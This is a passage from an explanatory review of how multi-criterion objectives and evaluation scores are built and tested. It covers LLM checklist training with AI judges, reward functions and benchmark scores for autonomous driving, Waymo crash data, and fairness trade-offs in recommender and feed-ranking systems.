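| Weighted checklist (RLCF) | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, single score | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beat the weighted checklist, which barely improved on the original model on Arena-Hard. But RLCF's judge scores each answer by itself while PROSPER's compares pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how items are combined. The weighted checklist's score of 17.2 also considerably understates that method. The model its inventors released scored 28.1 on the same measure, above the original model's 25.3 but well below PROSPER's 37.6.

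Comparing PROSPER with simplified versions of itself is a fairer test. On Arena-Hard, judging the items separately added 5.0 points and using the worst rival added 1.6. On AlpacaEval, the version with a single score matched the full method, and it came first after the correction for length. No version replaced the worst item with a plain average of the same pairwise scores, which would have tested the worst-criterion rule most directly. Zhang and colleagues used Arena-Hard to decide what share of the answer pairs to train on, so PROSPER's scores there may be slightly inflated.

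With a 3-billion-parameter model, PROSPER came first on all four measures. It scored 26.0 on Arena-Hard, against 22.8 for the weighted checklist and 20.6 for the original model. The single-score version did worse than the original model this time on length-corrected AlpacaEval, scoring 7.4 against 12.8. Separate judging may therefore be the safer choice, even though it didn't always win.

PROSPER did less well on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following precise instructions, which Zhang and colleagues included to check for side effects. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 72.6 to 71.7, while the fixed-rival version scored 72.3. On the test of precise instructions, the original model scored 71.2, the fixed-rival version 73.8 and PROSPER 69.5. These losses are small, but they show that a model trained on its worst checklist item can still get worse at something that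 isn't on the checklist.

Separate judging also takes a lot of computation. Scoring the answers for one pass through the data took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, while updating the model took about 3 hours on 8.

### What AI judges leave untested

Language models did nearly all the work that people did in the methods described in earlier sections. One model wrote the checklists, another compared answers during training, and a third, GPT-5-mini, graded the two main benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues chose the training judge partly because it agreed relatively well with their own judgements, but they did not ask a wider group of people which answers they preferred. In their test on 500 new requests, PROSPER's answers beat the original model's about three quarters of the time, but the judge was the same model that had compared answers during PROSPER's training.

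The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people's preferences on a single item form cycles as often as the judge's do. A model's cycles may come from inconsistent answers to similar questions, while a population's can come from real disagreement, as with the 23 riders. Training on the worst item may be a sensible response to both kinds of cycle, but only a study with people could show whether they like the result.

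The judge's scores also differ in meaning from win shares in a survey. The judge rated each pair from 0 to 4, and the researchers averaged repeated ratings and converted them to a 0-to-1 scale. A score of 0.75 can mean that the judge consistently found an answer "somewhat better", whereas a win share of 0.75 means that a quarter of the comparisons went the other way. If a quarter of users found an answer offensive, a single judge that rated answers as the majority did might never identify tone as the worst item.

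## Vehicle safety

Researchers who train driving systems with reinforcement learning have mostly chosen the weights on collisions, speed and comfort themselves. Others have asked people to judge how the systems drive, or have scored the driving with fixed rules and checked the scores against people's judgements. None of these methods directly measures how often a car crashes on the road.

### Weights set by hand

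*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning, and examined the reward functions of ten closely. For eight of the ten, the researchers explained how they chose the reward function, and all eight used trial and error. They trained a system, watched it drive, and changed the weights or the list of measurements until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way may suit only the training method and training length used.

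Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Presumably everyone involved would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

A more demanding test finds the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point. Suppose a designer gives one point per kilometre of progress and takes away 100 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, arriving scores 10, crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked scores 0, so this reward function passes the simple test. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked score the same on average when

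10p − 95(1 − p) = 0.

This gives p = 95/105, or 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash brings the distance to ten trips, or 100 kilometres. The reward function therefore favours driving over staying parked for any car that covers more than 100 kilometres between crashes.

The length of the trip doesn't affect this result, because the break-even distance under these rewards is the collision penalty divided by the points per kilometre. In a recent American comparison, described at the end of this section, human drivers crashed about once every 400,000 kilometres. To set the same standard, a designer would need a penalty of 400,000 points instead of 100.

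All nine published reward functions, even the most crash-averse, would have scored driving above staying parked for a system that crashed at 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37 to allow for alcohol, but it would have to be too low by a factor of 2,000 to change this result. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

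These were research systems from 2017 to 2020, so the result doesn't show how any company sets its weights today. The designers also had a reason to keep penalties small. A system crashes constantly when it first starts learning, and with a realistic penalty, its best policy may be never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

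Another proposal is to express all the measurements in money, so that the designer can add them without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death worth $11.60. Some aims, such as progress toward a destination, are harder to price. Passengers would probably prefer a taxi service that cancels half its trips to one that always drops them off halfway, although both make the same average progress.

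### The 2020 driving study

Bhatia and colleagues also started from hand-set weights, but used them only to produce cars for people to compare. They built five driving policies by putting different weights on nine features, such as speed, distance from the centre of the lane and closeness to other objects. Their letters have nothing to do with policies A and B in the running example. The last two columns give the make-up of two mixtures, R1 and R2, which the researchers computed from people's answers:

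| Policy | What the researchers built it to do | Share in R1 | Share in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep to the right-hand lane and drive slowly | 9% | 1% |
| B | Keep to the left-hand lane and drive as fast as possible | 15% | 1% |
| C | Drive conservatively and avoid collisions | 30% | 31% |
| D | Move towards other cars and obstacles | 15% | 2% |
| E | Keep to the centre lane and get ahead of other cars | 31% | 65% |

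In the first phase, Bhatia and colleagues recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person compared all ten pairs of policies by watching short overhead animations of a car driving along an empty road, then past a series of cones, then among other cars. They then said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and at lower risk of collision, and which they would choose to take them to their destination. The published win shares fit 44 answers per pair but not 50 (a share of 0.45, for instance, would require 22.5 answers out of 50), so the researchers probably dropped a few people's answers.

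Policy C won the overall vote, with between 57% and 75% against each of the others. It also won under all nine sets of weights for the five criteria. One set came from people's own ratings of importance, two from regressions on the overall votes, and the researchers fixed the other six in advance. C did badly only on quickness against B, with a win share of 11%. Its win shares against B on the other four criteria were about 70%, so B would have beaten C only if quickness had carried more than roughly a third of the total weight. None of the six sets fixed in advance gave quickness more than 30%.

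The researchers computed R1 and R2 from two target sets:

- The set behind R1 required a win share of at least 0.4 on collision risk, 0.2 on quickness and 0.3 on each of the other three criteria.
- The set behind R2 required at least 0.25 on every criterion, and a total of at least 0.9 for "less aggressive" and "less collision risk" together.

In the second phase, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the five original policies. R1 lost to C, which 71% of people preferred, and to E, which 61% preferred. R2 beat C by 27 votes to 14 (66%). It also beat A, B and D, and beat E by one vote.

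### What the study supports

If people were indifferent between R2 and C, there would be about a 3% chance that 14 or fewer of the 41 would choose C, which is the one-sided p-value of 0.03 that Bhatia and colleagues report. But their hypothesis was that at least one of the two mixtures would beat C, which gave them two chances to succeed. The usual correction for this doubles the p-value to 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but a study of this size needs repeating.

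R1 may have lost partly because of which Blackwell winner the calculation happened to select. Based on the first-phase win shares, policy E alone met every floor in R1's target set, so E was also a Blackwell winner, as were many mixtures. R1 was one of those mixtures and included 15% of policy D. R2's target set was much tighter. Among mixtures of only C and E, it allowed only those with 29% to 33% C.

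The published tables also make it possible to check the averaging rule, which the whole calculation depends on. The rule predicts a mixture's win share against C on each criterion from the first-phase results, and the second phase provides the actual figure:

| Win share against C | R1, predicted | R1, actual | R2, predicted | R2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
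| More predictable | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Quicker | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| More conservative | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Less collision risk | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Overall preference | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The rule predicted that R1 and R2 would do about equally well against C on every criterion, but people judged the two cars very differently. The largest errors are about three times what chance would explain with this many raters. Bhatia and colleagues expected averaging to fail for overall preferences but hold within each criterion, but here it fails about as badly on "more conservative" as it does overall. R1 also missed three of its own floors when people watched it. For example, its win share against C on "more conservative" was 0.20, below the floor of 0.3.

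Different people took part in the two phases, which may explain some of the gap. A more likely reason is that the car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so raters judged a blend of driving styles rather than a lottery between them. A reviewer of Bhatia and colleagues' paper asked why they had chosen 18 steps and whether this allowed a fair comparison. People might have rated the car quite differently if it had drawn only one policy per ride.

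The criteria also overlapped, as another reviewer complained. The win shares for "less aggressive" and "more conservative" were within 0.07 of each other on nine of the ten pairs of policies, so asking both questions gave the researchers little more information than asking one.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can prefer a blend of driving styles to the best single style, and that none of nine weighted sums would have found that blend. It is much weaker evidence for the method used to find it. R2 did well partly because people liked it far more than the calculation had predicted, and a designer who combined C and E by hand might have done as well.

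### A driving score made of rules

The raters in that study had to guess the risk of a collision by eye. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving systems, calculates it with fixed rules. A system receives camera images from a real drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds, which a simulator then plays out. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the current formula, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

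EPDMS = (product of four penalty terms) × (weighted average of five quality terms).

The penalty terms measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. Each is 1 if the car complies and 0 if it doesn't, although the terms for collisions and direction can also be ½. The quality terms are progress (with a weight of 5), time to collision (5), lane keeping (2) and two measures of comfort (2 each). Progress can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other four are either 0 or 1.

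Suppose one car makes good progress and drives perfectly except that it runs a red light. Another breaks none of the four rules but is slow, uncomfortable and badly positioned in its lane:

| | Runs a red light | Slow and uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the penalty terms | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Progress | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Time to collision | 1 | 1 |
| Lane keeping | 1 | 0 |
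| Each measure of comfort | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average of the quality terms | 15.5/16 = 0.97 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| **EPDMS** | **0** | **0.44** |
| Plain average of all nine terms | 0.88 | 0.60 |

With a plain average, the car that ran the light would easily score highest. Multiplying the scores works like the veto described for checklists, but it hides how severe a failure was, because a car that runs a light on an empty road and a car that hits a pedestrian can both score zero.

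The veto applies only within a scene, and a system's final result is an average over many scenes, so Knox and colleagues' question about indifference points arises again. Suppose a cautious system scores 0.95 in every scene, while a bolder one scores 0.97 except when it crashes and scores 0. The bolder system has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than about 2% of scenes. No company would accept that trade on the road, although the benchmark's scenes last seconds and are deliberately difficult, so the 2% doesn't convert into crashes per kilometre.

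A rule can also be wrong for the situation, such as when a car must enter the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues therefore added a human filter, which ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, a guide from an open-source driving project, notes that one of the comfort measures bypasses the filter. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may excuse real mistakes, since human driving isn't always safe. The filter also complicates comparisons between systems. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after a correction to the filter under separate names.

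The benchmark also tests whether a system can recover from small errors. Its designers rendered artificial views from positions near the human driver's path. They multiply a system's score on the original view by its average score on the artificial ones, giving more weight to views closer to where the system was heading. Across 83 driving systems, a version of this score had a correlation of 0.89 with results from a simulator in which the car reacts continuously to its surroundings, compared with 0.83 without the artificial views. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

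The weights of 5 and 2 are still the benchmark designers' choices, and they affect which systems win. In March 2026, the system with the highest score on the leaderboard passed one of the two comfort checks in only 36% of the original scenes. Developers also tune their own systems' weights to the benchmark. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a system that predicts each term for many possible paths and picks the path with the best combined score. For the older version of the benchmark, the system uses the official weights of 5 for progress and 5 for time to collision. For the newer version, the paper raises them to 15 and 14, leaves comfort at 2, and checks the change on one of the benchmark's own sets of scenes. Knox and colleagues warned about this kind of adjustment, although here it affects how the system chooses a path and not how the benchmark defines good driving.

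### Why human drivers lose points

Trained human drivers drove the routes that NAVSIM uses, so a good score should rate them almost perfectly. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the drivers averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. They almost never broke the collision or drivable-area rules, but lost points mainly on lane keeping and progress, averaging 0.87 on each in the test scenes. They also lost some points on comfort, which Song and colleagues did not pursue because it is hard to judge from images.

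A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, whatever the reason. The progress term divides the distance the car covers by the distance a rule-based planner would have covered, so a driver who slows down out of caution or courtesy loses points.

Suppose a van has stopped at the side of the road. One driver edges around it, scoring 0.95 on progress and 0 on lane keeping. Another car stays in its lane behind the van, scoring 0.65 and 1. If everything else is perfect, the score without the human filter is

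- for edging around the van, (4.75 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.86;
- for staying behind it, (3.25 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.89.

Failing lane keeping lowers the score as much as losing 0.4 of progress, so waiting scores higher. If the recorded human driver also edged around the van, the filter would set lane keeping to 1 for both cars, and edging around would score higher, at 0.98 to 0.89. Song and colleagues' formula has no filter, so some of their criticism may not apply to the official version.

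### Testing the score against people's preferences

Song and colleagues paired human drivers' paths with alternatives, choosing cases in which the human driver had scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, or in which the two terms conflicted. On 1,166 test pairs, a human judge preferred the path with the higher EPDMS only 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

Song and colleagues chose scenes where they expected EPDMS to fail, so this result doesn't mean that it is worse than a coin toss in general. In 503 of the pairs, the paths differed only in that the alternative made more progress, so EPDMS favoured it every time. The judge preferred the human driver's slower path in 304 of them. The only judge was the paper's main author, so nobody knows how often other people would have agreed.

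DriveCritic is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Song and colleagues trained it to choose between two paths using camera views, a map and the scores for lane keeping and progress. It matched the judge on 76.0% of the pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training. However, the judge preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking that path would have matched the judge 78.2% of the time. DriveCritic couldn't follow this rule because it had no label showing which path was the human's, although the benchmark does have that information. Swapping the order of the two paths also changed the model's answer in about 18% of cases.

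A model that only chooses between two paths doesn't show how good either one is. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model the narrower task of deciding which rules make sense in the scene. Ordinary code then applies those rules and scores each path by the weighted average of the results. In the van example, the model should drop lane keeping. The weighted average of the other four quality terms would then be 13.75/14 = 0.98 for edging around the van and 12.25/14 = 0.88 for staying behind it.

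Annotators watched recordings of human driving that had scored badly under the rules and judged whether the driving was reasonable in context. This gave the researchers 33,577 labelled two-second samples for training and testing the system, of which 15.3% showed bad driving. On 1,083 test samples, they measured the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen reasonable drive scored higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, where guessing gives 50%.

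| | Telling reasonable from unreasonable driving (AUC) | Agreement with preferences on 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| DriveCritic | not tested | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The 862 pairs are those left in the DriveCritic data after Sun, Xie and colleagues removed the ones they considered ambiguous. Choosing the path closest to the human driver's was right on 70.5% of these pairs, so DriveJudge clearly beats that rule, whereas DriveCritic did not clearly beat it on the original pairs. EPDMS matched the judge's choice on about 483 of the original 1,166 pairs but on about 487 of the remaining 862, which is impossible if the score and the labels stayed the same. The two papers probably used different versions of one or the other.

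DriveJudge agrees better with people but may be weaker on safety. Its published formula is a weighted average without multiplied penalties, so a collision lowers the score but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. Its seven rules don't include traffic lights. The model could also wrongly drop a rule that matters, although its instructions say that the collision rules are always critical when other road users or obstacles are visible. A company could avoid these risks and still take context into account if it kept the multiplied penalties and let the model drop only the rules for lane keeping, progress and comfort.

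Sun, Xie and colleagues also scored eight recent versions of driving systems, all of which did better under DriveJudge than under EPDMS. They take this as a sign that EPDMS's fixed rules undervalue modern systems. They may be right, but a scoring method that allows failures to be excused will tend to give higher scores whether or not the excuses are justified.

### Judged safety and crash rates

Driverless cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

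Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. At an 82% reduction, that implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

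The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, but the size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted and where the cars drive. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the IIHS result. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) cautions that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

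Passengers could hardly discover this difference in crash rates from their own rides. At the IIHS rates, someone who rode ten miles every day would expect one crash in about 214 years with Waymo and one in about 67 years with a human driver. People who say which car has "less collision risk" are therefore judging signs of risk, such as hard braking or a narrow gap, which can make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) describes driverless vehicles as unnerving while reporting Waymo's better safety record. Conversely, a car might drive smoothly and without hesitation but fail to recognise a rare hazard, and people might rate it highly until it crashed.

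Crash rates leave out some things that people can judge. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. They separate road safety, which concerns how the car moves, from the safety of the people a ride affects, including those it passes at the kerb. A company could treat the two kinds of evidence as separate criteria, with a minimum standard for measured crashes and a win share for how safe people feel. If one question about "safety" combined them, a reassuring manner could make up for a worse crash record.

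Crash data arrive too slowly to guide most design decisions. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, 50 million miles produce 64 crashes. A new version of the software that was 20% safer would have about 51 over the same distance, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 13. The data are enough to distinguish Waymo from human drivers, but not to choose between two similar versions of Waymo's software. Designers have to make that choice using simulations, rule-based scores and people's judgements.

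Little is known about whether those substitutes predict crashes. Cao and colleagues validated EPDMS against another simulator. The tests of DriveCritic and DriveJudge used human opinions of short stretches of driving, and Sun, Xie and colleagues have not yet tried their score in a simulation where the car's actions change what happens next. A company with a large fleet could partly test this by scoring its past software versions with each method and checking whether the versions that scored worse also crashed more often. It would need versions that differed a lot in safety, or many more miles driven with each.

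## Fairness in recommender systems

A company can't count unfair recommendations until someone has decided what makes them unfair. At least three parties have a stake in that decision. Users want useful recommendations. People and firms whose work the system might recommend, such as musicians and newspapers, want an audience. The platform wants users to keep coming back. The thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) separates fairness to users from fairness to items, and notes that each can concern individuals or groups.

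### Two measures that disagree

Suppose a news site shows all its readers the same four articles in the same order. National papers wrote N1 and N2, and local papers wrote L1 and L2. Three quarters of the readers live in the city and the rest in the country. The site knows what share of each group finds each article useful:

| | N1 | N2 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City readers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
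| Country readers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The four positions, from top to bottom, get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of readers' attention. The local papers' exposure share is the total attention that goes to the positions their articles fill. Quality for a group of readers is the sum of each article's usefulness to them multiplied by its share of attention. For example, with the order N1, L1, L2, N2, quality for city readers is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.70.

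| | Order | Local papers' exposure | Quality, city | Quality, country | Quality, all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | N1, L1, L2, N2 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Equal quality | N1, N2, L1, L2 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Compromise | L1, N2, N1, L2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

No order of these articles gives both exactly equal exposure and exactly equal quality. The compromise comes close, but both groups of readers would be better off with the equal-quality order. City readers, local papers and a site that wants the highest average would all choose the equal-exposure order, but country readers would object.

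Personalising the page would ease the conflict. If each group got its own best order, quality would be 0.70 for city readers and 0.67 for country readers. Local papers would get 45% of the exposure, and someone would still have to decide whether that is enough.

### Models that vote for people

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people affected to settle a conflict of this kind. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff chose the charities by hand, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food where the need was greatest could mean longer drives for volunteers.

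Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary charities should get a donation. The charities differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other respects. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them preferred the fitted model to the rules they had written. In the 14 cases with published figures, the fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers to new questions, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules.

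How the researchers asked also affected what people valued. One staff member favoured poorer areas when writing rules, but gave more weight to travel time when comparing charities, because the comparisons made her think of daily operations.

For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member then chooses from the top twelve. Participants proposed how to divide the votes among the groups, and on average they gave staff 46%, charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the eight charity representatives had three.

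Lee and colleagues tested the method by replaying 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all charities get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of charities | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

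The new allocation was more even and reached poorer areas without longer drives. But the replay compared the models only with the staff and a lottery, which had a Gini index of 32. A simple formula that favoured nearby charities in poor areas might have done as well as the vote. The Gini index also weights every charity equally, so a programme that feeds 20 clients counts as much as a pantry that feeds 500.

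Lee and colleagues consider strategic answers unlikely to succeed, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This is convincing about someone who wants to steer one particular delivery, but less so about a volunteer who wants shorter drives in general and could simply exaggerate the importance of travel time.

### Finding one person's trade-off

A designer may instead want to know how much accuracy a person would give up for fairness. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, study classifiers, which sort cases into categories, but a system that decides whether to show someone a job advertisement is a classifier too. They assume that the person judges systems by

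total cost = (1 − t) × cost of errors + t × cost of gaps between groups,

where t is the weight on fairness.

Suppose system X fails to show the advertisement to 10% of interested users, with a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women. System Y misses 14% but has a gap of only 2 points. If the costs are just these percentages, the total cost is 10 for X, whatever t is, and 14 − 12t for Y. These are equal when t is one third, so a person who prefers Y must have a higher t. The designer can then offer a pair that ties in the middle of the remaining range, and repeat this after each answer. Ten more answers would determine t to within about a thousandth.

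The full problem is harder because some errors may matter more than others, and so may gaps between some groups. Hiranandani and colleagues first compare systems that treat every group identically, so that the answers depend only on the errors. They then give some groups a system that always predicts the same category, which makes it clear which group has the higher rate of each error. From these answers they work out the weights on the gaps, and then they search for t.

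In tests with 100 simulated judges for each combination of two to five categories and two to five groups, the method closely recovered the judges' weights. On four real data sets, ranking 100 classifiers by the recovered weights gave almost exactly the same order as the simulated judges did. Standard measures such as accuracy matched the judges' order less closely.

The experiment used simulated judges, and the number of questions would be a problem for real people. With the experiment's settings, and assuming each round halves the range, the method takes roughly 550 comparisons for two categories and two groups, and nearly 68,000 for five of each. The simulated judges also followed the assumed formula, which real people might not.

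Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a whole population could act as the judge. A website would run two systems side by side and treat the one with more engagement as preferred. This would supply many comparisons, but users who click more on one system haven't said that it is fairer, and most of them can't see how it treats other users.

### An agent for each concern

The research platform SCRUF-D gives votes to fairness concerns instead of people. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) describes each concern as an agent with three functions. The first measures how fair recent recommendations have been with respect to that concern, the second measures how well the concern suits the current user, and the third ranks the items. The platform uses the first two to decide which agents take part in a given recommendation. A voting rule then combines their rankings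 with an ordinary recommender's ranking.

Suppose local papers should get 50% of exposure on a personalised news site but have recently had 30%, a shortfall of 40% of their target. New writers should get 20% and have had 18%, a shortfall of 10%. The current reader's compatibility is 0.9 with local news and 0.5 with new writers. One simple allocation rule multiplies shortfall by compatibility, which gives 0.36 for local papers and 0.05 for new writers, and picks one group's agent with probability proportional to these values. It therefore picks the local papers' agent 88% of the time.

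If the ordinary recommender ranks the articles N1, N2, L1, and the agent ranks L1 first and ties the other two, the Borda scores are 2.5 for N1, 2 for L1 and 1.5 for N2, so the local article moves from third place to second. As local papers approach their target, their agent takes part less often, so the site doesn't need to find a fixed weight that works for every mix of readers.

Someone still has to choose the fairness targets and how to measure them. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) points out that its allocation method assumes the agents' measurements are comparable. Weighted sums have the same problem with units. An agent that exaggerated its shortfall would have more influence. Matching agents to compatible users limits how much each reader gives up, but it may mean that local newspapers reach only people who already read them.

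### What a deployed feed adds up

X, formerly Twitter, published the weights behind its For You feed in August 2026. The system predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways and scores the post by a weighted sum of these probabilities. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights are negative for blocking the author (−31), choosing "not interested" (−43), muting (−59) and reporting the post (−234).

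With invented probabilities for two posts, the sum works like this:

| Response | Weight | Holiday photo | Points | Political insult | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.129 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.057** | | **0.108** |

The insult scores almost twice as high, although only a fifth as many people would like it. The penalty for a report is large but has little effect here because reports are rare.

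Platforms change these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of an earlier release. The newest figures, from about the start of December 2026, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by a user called Mick. A like now adds 0.708 points, and "not interested" subtracts 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. Relative to likes, the penalty has fallen, from about 86 likes to 79, because the weight on likes rose faster, although Mick presents it as higher. X has also started labelling posts that fish for replies, and may no longer count predicted replies to them, though Mick couldn't confirm that this step is active.

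These weights all concern how one user will respond to one post. None measures a group's share of exposure or compares quality between groups. X does make some adjustments that help smaller or less prolific authors. According to Mick, it tries out new posts on strangers when the author's account has under 50,000 followers, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a penalty that limits repeated posts by the same author.

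### Engagement and stated preferences

Engagement would be a reasonable objective if it tracked what people want from a feed. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) tested this on 715 American users of X. The study surveyed them on 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed reflected their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

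The gap was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. This may be a failure of equal quality, since an algorithm that optimizes for engagement for everyone served one group's stated values worse than the other's.

Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values, but Democrats' replies correlated slightly negatively with their values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates this result by saying that people engage more with content they disagree with, which doesn't fit the figures for likes and reposts. The evidence on replies is thin, because only 149 people supplied the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers analysed, and replies were 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still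 needs a causal test. They collected the feeds in late 2024, so the results don't show how the 2026 weights perform.

Other studies also find a gap between what engagement ranking promotes and what users want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users only slightly preferred the engagement ranking to a chronological one, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it picked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values their feeds should promote and found that the resulting rankings were uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

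Stated preferences also have drawbacks. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt better off with the second and were more willing to pay for it. A platform that measured only enjoyment would therefore reject a feed that its users valued more.

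In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults thought about what other people should see, and they judged the balance of a whole feed instead of one post at a time. A designer who wants to know what they consider fair to others should therefore ask them to compare whole feeds.

The wording of survey questions also affects what they measure. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a survey with one question about whether recommendations are equally accurate for different types of users, followed by another about whether platforms promote different users' content fairly. These questions measure different kinds of judgement, since someone could consider the accuracy unequal but fair. Evidence from people using real recommenders is also limited. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a review of methods that match recommendations to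 a desired mix, cites four papers with user studies, and a study of popularity bias in music had only 56 participants.

### Whether a majority can decide what a minority is owed

If the news site held a vote, the equal-exposure order would probably win, because it serves city readers best and they are three quarters of the voters. Asking which order is fairer might not change the result, because city readers could sincerely answer that local papers deserve half the exposure without noticing that this order is worse for country readers.

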